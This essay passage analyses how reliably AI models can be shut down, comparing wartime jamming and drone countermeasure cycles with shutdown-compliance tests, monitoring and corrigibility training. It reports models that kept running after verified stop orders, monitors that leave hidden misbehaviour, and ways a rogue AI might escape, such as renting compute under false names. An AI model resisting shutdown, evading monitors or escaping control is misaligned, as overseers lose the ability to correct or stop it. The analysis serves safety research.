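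Shutdown tests are generally hard to interpret because a model told to finish a task and then notified that it will shut down has two instructions, and it may not be clear which takes priority. A model that carries on may be avoiding shutdown, or it may have misread the user's instructions. It may also have treated the notice as possibly fake, since anyone who can supply text to a model can pretend to be its operator.

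In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) reduced the second kind of doubt by giving seven models a way to check a digital signature on the request. With this check, the models failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of requests, depending on the setting. Non-compliance was higher without it in most comparisons. Some models still did not comply after confirming that the request was genuine. Confusion about authority therefore probably explains much of the resistance in such tests, but not all of it.

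Without the signature, some of the models that complied most readily with genuine stop requests also complied with fake ones that the researchers had planted in the models' data. Ukrainian soldiers exploited the same weakness when they brought down Russian drones by spoofing. A developer who makes a model ignore unverified stop requests makes it harder to disable, but this can give its owner more control over it.

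Other readings of the evidence are more worrying. Biyani and colleagues point out that their tests would count a model as fully compliant if it kept its operator from ever asking for a shutdown. They gave the models goals only through the task, and they think a model that acquired harmful goals in training might resist more. Low rates can also matter when many agents are running. At the 1.4 per cent rate found in the tests on recorded work by software developers, about 14 of 1,000 agents would keep running after an order to stop.

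Nobody can safely test a model in a situation where it could cause a real catastrophe, so the direct evidence that Thorstad finds missing may never exist. The difficulty of testing does not make the claim true. But if ordinary coding tasks reveal little about how a model would behave in a catastrophe, the low rates in those tests are also weak reassurance. For now, the tests suggest only that telling a model to stop usually works, that it works better when the order is clear and verifiable, and that it is not reliable enough to be the only means of shut-off.

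### Correcting only what someone notices

In training, a developer can discourage only the bad behaviour that a person or a monitor has noticed. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute, it is typical to have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. If the monitor notices some kinds of bad behaviour more easily than others, training can leave mainly the kinds it misses.

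Suppose a model starts with 200 tendencies to misbehave, half of them open and half quiet. In each round of training, the monitor detects 90 per cent of the open ones and 10 per cent of the quiet ones, and training removes all those it detects.

| Round | Open, at the start | Quiet, at the start | Noticed and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 81 | 9 |

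Between the first round and the third, the number of problems noticed falls by 91 per cent, but the number that exist falls by only 59 per cent, from 200 to 82. Nearly all of the remaining problems are hard to notice. This can happen even if the model isn't hiding anything. In the military cases, engineers deliberately hardened the machine to withstand an enemy, whereas here the developer's own corrections could make a model's faults harder to find without anyone intending it.

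In the *ShutdownMod* results, a check that counted only open refusals and requests for delay would have missed most of the non-compliance on the two coding benchmarks.

The example assumes that correcting one kind of behaviour has no effect on the other, which may be too pessimistic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that training a model on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects. If open and quiet misbehaviour have a common cause, correcting one could reduce the other. A developer can also keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure the result, so that training does not select for behaviour that passes those checks.

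Training also cannot directly correct behaviour in situations that never arise during it. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a model was equally likely to learn any goal that fitted its training, and constructed new situations in which most of those goals favoured avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because models learn general features of situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it never saw one in training. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to honour ordinary stop requests would probably honour many unfamiliar ones too. It is uncertain how far this extends to requests unlike any in training.

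Selection becomes a bigger problem if monitors detect less. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could deteriorate. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If that continues, developers will find less to correct in training, and emergency procedures that begin with a monitor's alert will start later or not at all.

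### Training models to accept correction

Developers also try to make models accept being switched off. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. Under it, Claude should not undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down" AI systems. Claude may object openly, and may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, like a conscientious objector. But if those overseers want to pause it, it should not lie, sabotage their efforts or try to escape.

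The main argument compares four possibilities, because neither Anthropic nor Claude can yet be sure that training has given Claude good values.

| | Claude accepts correction | Claude does not |
|---|---|---|
| Its values are good | Little is lost | Things may go well, but by luck |
| Its values are bad | People can avert a disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

This resembles the off-switch game, since uncertainty is again the reason to defer, but the robot in that game stops deferring once it is confident enough and thinks people err too often. Under the constitution, Claude is meant to accept correction even when it is confident in its own reasoning, and to value this for its own sake, so that its behaviour does not depend on agreeing with the argument for deferring. If training achieves this, it removes the weakness in the last row of the earlier table.

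Askell and colleagues say that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Anthropic's Fable 5 was among the most compliant models in *ShutdownMod* when it could verify requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did about as well, and the tests were not designed to show what caused the difference between models. Developers also train agents to finish long tasks without giving up, which may make them less likely to accept an interruption. Some of the models that failed to stop gave unfinished work as their reason.

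Commenters on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Claude's new constitution*, worry that a model with values of its own might conclude that it has to resist oversight to serve the greater good. A model that only follows its current instructions would have no such reason to resist. The commenters add that if a model is supposed to have complicated goals, its failure to cooperate is no longer a clear warning that something is wrong. Askell and colleagues answer part of this by pointing out that a fully obedient AI is only as good as the people who command it. They want Claude to be nearly but not fully obedient, and they concede that their approach may be wrong.

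Another approach is to try to make a model indifferent to how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in simple games of varying length. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had, without favouring longer games. Thorstad objects that this indifference reduces performance. Suppose an agent can choose between a short game with 1 coin and a long one with 99. An indifferent agent picks each half the time and averages 50 coins, while an ordinary agent picks the long game and gets 99. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this loss. A developer may be reluctant to accept it if competitors do not accept a similar one.

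Training a model to accept correction also requires deciding whose correction it should accept. Under the constitution, Claude owes no cooperation to thieves who steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or to a group inside Anthropic that bypasses the company's official decisions. When no signature proves who is giving an instruction, the model has to judge from context whether the source is legitimate, and it could obey an impostor or refuse a real overseer. A government can influence Claude through regulations that Anthropic has to follow, but a foreign state attacking a data centre is not an overseer under the constitution. Even if this training works perfectly, it makes shut-off by the owner more reliable, while disruption by anyone else may be no more reliable than before.

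## How the cases compare, and how far they carry over to AI

Training a model to accept a stop order makes the model easier for its owner to stop. Since 1943, people hardening machines against an enemy have sometimes made them harder for their owners to stop. The table compares the cases. "At least" means that nobody had yet fielded a full countermeasure, and "never tried" marks a proposal.

| Case | Target | Effect at first use | Time to counter | Answer | Owner's control afterwards |
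|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided bombs, 1943–1944 | Control link | Unclear | At least 8 months | Wire, never fielded | Unchanged |
| Chaff, 1943 | Radar | Bomber losses fell from 6.1 to 1.5 per cent | About 5 months | Freer tactics, new radar | Weaker |
| Excalibur shells, 2023 | Satellite signal | Hits fell from 55 to 6 per cent over some months | At least 9 months | None | None to begin with |
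| Shahed drones, 2022–2026 | Satellite signal | Unknown | Still contested | Better antennas, then a radio link | Stronger, until Ukraine jammed the link over Kyiv |
| Small drones, 2023–2026 | Control link | Unknown | About a year for Russia | Cable or onboard vision | Stronger with cable, weaker with vision |
| Microwave weapons | Electronics | All 61 drones in a maker's test | No use in war to measure | Shielding | Weaker if the maker removes the antenna |
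| Botnets, 2009–2025 | Servers, domains and copies | From a slight dip to near-total loss | 2 days to 9½ months | New versions | Regained, mostly over new machines |
| Starlink cut-off, 2026 | Supplier's service | Russian terminals failed along most of the front | At least 10 months | Partial substitutes | Weaker at long range |
| Chip licences | Permission to run | Never tried | – | Probably broken locks and other suppliers | Shared with the licensing authority |
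| Emergency plans for a rogue AI | Power, network, electronics | Never tried | – | Probably backup power and dispersal | Depends on the protection |
| Stop orders to AI models | The model's compliance | 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of verifiable orders failed in tests | No opponent | Training | Stronger if training works |

Only chaff and Excalibur have a measured effect in war, and Excalibur's figure covers months of fighting. The methods that went longest without an answer were not necessarily the best, because the Luftwaffe ran short of bombers, and gunners stopped using Excalibur, before anyone fielded an answer.

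### How often a losing method works

Opponents eventually countered many of these methods, but even if they counter every one, the disrupting side can still have a working method most of the time. That share of the time depends on how long opponents take to field hardening against each method and how long the disrupting side then takes to develop a new one that works.

share of time = time to counter ÷ (time to counter + time to next countermeasure)

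If a jammer works for six months and its users then need three months to find a new method, the share of time it works is 6 ÷ (6 + 3), or two thirds. For chaff the share was 5 ÷ 12, or 42 per cent, because the Germans took about five months to recover and the British began dropping strips that matched the new radar about seven months after that. This figure is a little low, since the old strips probably went on saving some aircraft.

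Only the ratio of the two periods matters. If both sides work twice as fast, the jammer's share is still two thirds.

A method that works two thirds of the time is well worth having for an army that faces drones every night, but it is much less reassuring if a single failure is irreversible. If three emergencies occur at random moments, far enough apart to be independent, the chance that the method works in all three is two thirds cubed, or about 30 per cent. An opponent who knows when the method has stopped working, and can choose when to act, can reduce that chance to zero by waiting until then.

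### Noticing, withdrawing and replacing

Zhang and colleagues at RAND stress speed, drawing on the history of radio and radar in the Second World War. Both sides in a war will see their systems fail, probably often, and the side that reacts faster gains the advantage. Reacting means noticing that the enemy has defeated a system, withdrawing it, and issuing a replacement. Zhang and colleagues estimated how long these steps would take for a military AI system that an enemy had learned to fool.

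| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable |
| Developing a patch or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Distributing a software update | Hours |
| Training people in the change | Weeks |

Whether people notice that a system has been fooled may depend on luck, on how often they make spot checks, or on statistical alerts. In RAND's scenario, an AI system searches for a hidden enemy asset and people review only what it reports finding, so they would never see the objects it missed. Suppose the enemy successfully hides ten vehicles a day, each in one image. If analysts recheck 1 per cent of the images the system passed as empty, they will find a hidden vehicle once every ten days on average, and if they recheck 10 per cent, they will find one a day.

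An army could save time by keeping a replacement model ready. RAND considered dividing the training data into several parts, training a separate model on each and holding all but one in reserve. If the enemy stole the model in use, the army could switch to another. But each model would learn from less data and be weaker, so RAND judged that this would usually do more harm than good.

A mathematical model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) also supports the emphasis on speed. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses and how much on responding to break-ins, and the attacker then decides how hard to try. Faster repair shortens each break-in and makes attacking less rewarding. When attacks were cheapest, the best plan put all the additional money into response. At a higher cost of attack, a defender who could pay for faster repair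 deterred the attacker by spending 2.58 units instead of 3.40, about 24 per cent less. These figures depend on the inputs chosen for the model, not on records of real attacks.

### How fast the cycle turns in Ukraine

New battlefield technology in Ukraine lasted about seven months in 2022 before something replaced it, according to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025). This fell to five or six months in 2023, three to four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. That would make the cycle roughly six times faster in three years, but the article gives no source for the numbers.

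Other estimates fall in a similar range. The drone analyst Samuel Bendett told CEPA that both sides were developing new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. A British air force commander quoted by Breaking Defense allowed eight weeks between versions. Molloy reports four to six weeks for major changes to Ukraine's long-range drones, and says that small FPV drones change faster.

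None of these is a time to counter, because a new version may restore little of the capability lost to jamming, or reach only a few units. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told The Strategist that the real competition was in "the ability to produce more", not in innovation. Paperwork can also cause delays, as when a Ukrainian charity invented a mobile repair workshop for drones in early 2023 and waited nine months for a certificate, although it had written the criteria itself.

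It is also doubtful that the cycle has kept getting shorter. In September 2026 Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project, said the technology at the front could change within several months (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*). The same month, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov warned that Russian Geran drones would soon carry 20-element antennas (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*). The first 16-element antenna had appeared in March 2025, so Russia needed about 18 months to add four elements.

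Ukraine's defence against Russia's new jet-powered drones offers a rare comparison of performance before and after adaptation. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, reports that Ukraine intercepted 50 to 60 per cent of them at the start of the summer and 77.4 per cent a few months later, so the share getting through fell from 40–50 per cent to about 23 per cent. Most of the improvement presumably came from shooting drones down rather than jamming them, but its timing fits a cycle of months better than one of weeks.

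### What happens when both sides spend more

A contest can also change character as it grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that rising investment on both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They show this with undiscovered software flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides search for them at random. Defenders repair whatever they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they alone have found:

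usable flaws = flaws attackers find × (10 − flaws defenders find) ÷ 10

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attackers can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each put little effort into searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching gives attackers more to exploit. As searching increases further, defenders find nearly all the flaws, leaving attackers few to exploit. The same can happen along a border, where a thin defence leaves gaps for a concentrated attack and a denser one closes them.

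The pattern depends on whether defenders can eventually cover every point of attack, and whether fully covering a point stops attacks there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders can do this against missiles, because they cannot surround a ship with a solid wall of interceptors. If each missile meets one interceptor that works 80 per cent of the time, on average two missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. More spending on both sides then always helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure about drone swarms, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several opponents in turn.

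In AI control, the developer is the defender in two contests. It has to close the ways a model could escape, and it may also want to protect its data centre from a hostile government. If the pattern holds for both, very high spending would make it harder for the model to escape and harder for outsiders to disable it. Making escape harder is good for control, but keeping outsiders from disabling the model is good only as long as the developer is able and willing to stop the model.

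Defenders are not guaranteed to reach the favourable end of the curve. The simple version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that no new flaws appear, but developers constantly change their software, which can introduce them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders benefit only if they invest.

Attackers also study the defences they face. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this with a formula in which investment lowers the chance of a break-in but loses some of its effect as attackers adapt. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent with no special effort on either side, and the defender's investment makes its defence five times as strong:

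0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 5) = 4.8 per cent

If attackers adapt and halve the effect of the investment, the defence is only three times as strong and the chance rises to 7.7 per cent. If their attacks also become twice as powerful, it rises to 14.3 per cent. The investment still helps, but much less than the defender would have expected from the first calculation. Bono finds that sharing warnings matters more as the number of places to defend grows. In the model, if a warning from one place fully improves detection everywhere else, attackers gain nothing from having more places to attack.

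*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side has the advantage may not be very useful, because the aim should be to help defence in either case. This is sensible advice for ordinary computer security but harder to apply to AI control, where a strong defence can protect a model both from thieves and from people trying to stop it in an emergency.

### Does disruption move decisions into the machine?

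Jamming seems to encourage autonomy. Zachary Kallenborn and Marcel Plichta, in the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers*, write that armies turned to onboard guidance because their enemies relied so heavily on jamming. In the same collection, Bendett and David Kirichenko describe the HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing that can apparently search for and attack targets without a signal. German night fighter crews also made more of their own decisions after chaff blinded the radar that guided them.

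Physical attack can have a similar effect. The Strategist reports that Russia has begun mass-producing Supercam drones with detectors that sense an approaching interceptor and automatically trigger evasive manoeuvres.

Several cases do not fit. Cables kept small drones under their pilots' control. Russia added radios to its Shaheds and looked for other links when it lost Starlink. Ukraine also attacks jammers directly, which requires no change to the drone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes strikes on Russian electronic warfare sites in the spring of 2026.

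Armies also have reasons other than jamming to want autonomy. Bendett and Kirichenko write that both armies want to involve operators less to protect trained people, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. The cases support a weaker rule, that makers restore performance in the cheapest way and move decisions into the machine when a replacement link would cost more or work worse. An AI agent already makes most of the decisions within its task, so cutting its link would shift fewer decisions to it.

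### Do attacks on a dependence last longer?

The Starlink cut-off suggests that they do, since Russia still has no full replacement. Ukraine doesn't have one either. In September 2026 the drone commander Yurii Fedorenko warned that without an alternative to Starlink, Ukraine could "lose the effectiveness of a significant number of strike crews", UNITED24 Media reported. Three weeks later, speed limits began to disrupt Ukraine's drones.

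But botnets also depended on servers and domain names, and their operators replaced these in weeks or months. Conversely, jamming attacked only a signal, yet it kept Excalibur ineffective for at least nine months.

The time needed to replace the target is the better predictor. It ranges from minutes for registering a domain name to years for building a satellite network. Signals vary just as much, since changing frequency was easy for some drones and hard for the German bombs. Money and motive also matter, because even an easy repair won't get made if the owner no longer cares about the machine.

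### How often does disabling succeed completely?

Partial success is much more common. In May 2026 Ukraine was intercepting 92 per cent of Shahed-type drones, according to Molloy, but even if only 5 to 10 per cent of a large attack gets through, it can significantly damage power stations over time. Chaff did not stop German fighters altogether, and many machines were still infected with Conficker after years of work against it.

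There are exceptions. Israel estimated that it and its partners shot down all of the roughly 170 drones that Iran launched on 14 April 2024, as Joshua Schwartz notes in the Modern War Institute collection. Israel and its partners had exceptionally strong defences and had to succeed for only one night. Single microwave pulses in tests and the WannaCry domain also stopped many targets at once because the targets shared a weakness.

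Whether a success counts as complete also depends on whether it is measured for one device or the whole force. A Starlink terminal that lost service was completely useless, but the army that owned it kept fighting. Jamming can bring down one drone and leave a hundred others in the air. This distinction matters most for software that can spread again from a few remaining copies.

### How AI differs from the machines in these cases

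AI developers have a large advantage over jamming crews, who attack machines that somebody else designed and often learn how they work from wreckage. Allied sailors, for example, spent weeks jamming the wrong frequency. An AI developer designs the model, chooses where it runs and can test a stop procedure every day. The advantage is limited because tests cannot reproduce every real emergency, and a capable model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

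Location also favours control, at least for the largest models. They need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity and cooling, so the building that houses them is hard to hide, unlike a drone crew in a cellar. But an outsider can find the building without learning what is running inside. The advantage also shrinks if a smaller model can do the same damage, or if a model has already copied itself to other people's computers.

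The makers of military drones want them to survive jamming, but an AI developer need not want its model to survive a shutdown, and no enemy forces it to remove the off switch. Without that pressure, the offense-defense cycle might never start. The developer may still harden the system for other reasons, such as keeping the service running when a data centre fails.

The choice of cases probably makes hardening look more common than it is. A long contest leaves records, while a method that works at once and is never countered may attract little attention. Suppose that out of 100 disabling methods, 40 fail immediately, 40 work and are never countered, and 20 lead to a visible contest. Someone who studies only the contests will find that all 20 methods were countered and may conclude that this always happens, when it happened to only a third of the 60 methods that worked.

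Short wars also leave cycles unfinished. Kallenborn and Plichta cite the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, in which drones gave Azerbaijan a significant advantage because Armenia had few defences against them. Ukraine and Russia have had years to adapt, large industries, and strong reasons to keep going. Not every owner of a machine can be expected to be as persistent.

An AI might adapt faster than people do, which counts against these reasons for optimism. All the times in the table are for countermeasures that people worked out. Suppose a rogue AI could get around each new method in one day, and people then needed 90 days to prepare the next. People would have a working method for 1 ÷ (1 + 90), or about 1 per cent, of the time.

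People could use AI to prepare their methods faster too, and if both sides gained equally, the share would not change. Bono gives a reason to expect unequal gains. Attackers can adapt as soon as they find a weakness, but defenders have to turn what they find into changes that do not break a working system. A rogue AI would worry less about breaking other people's computers, though a bad change could also damage the AI itself.

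Fast reasoning would help less when the countermeasure is a physical object, such as a satellite. An AI that had lost its chips would have to get access to more by breaking into other data centres, renting computing power under a false name or persuading someone to help.
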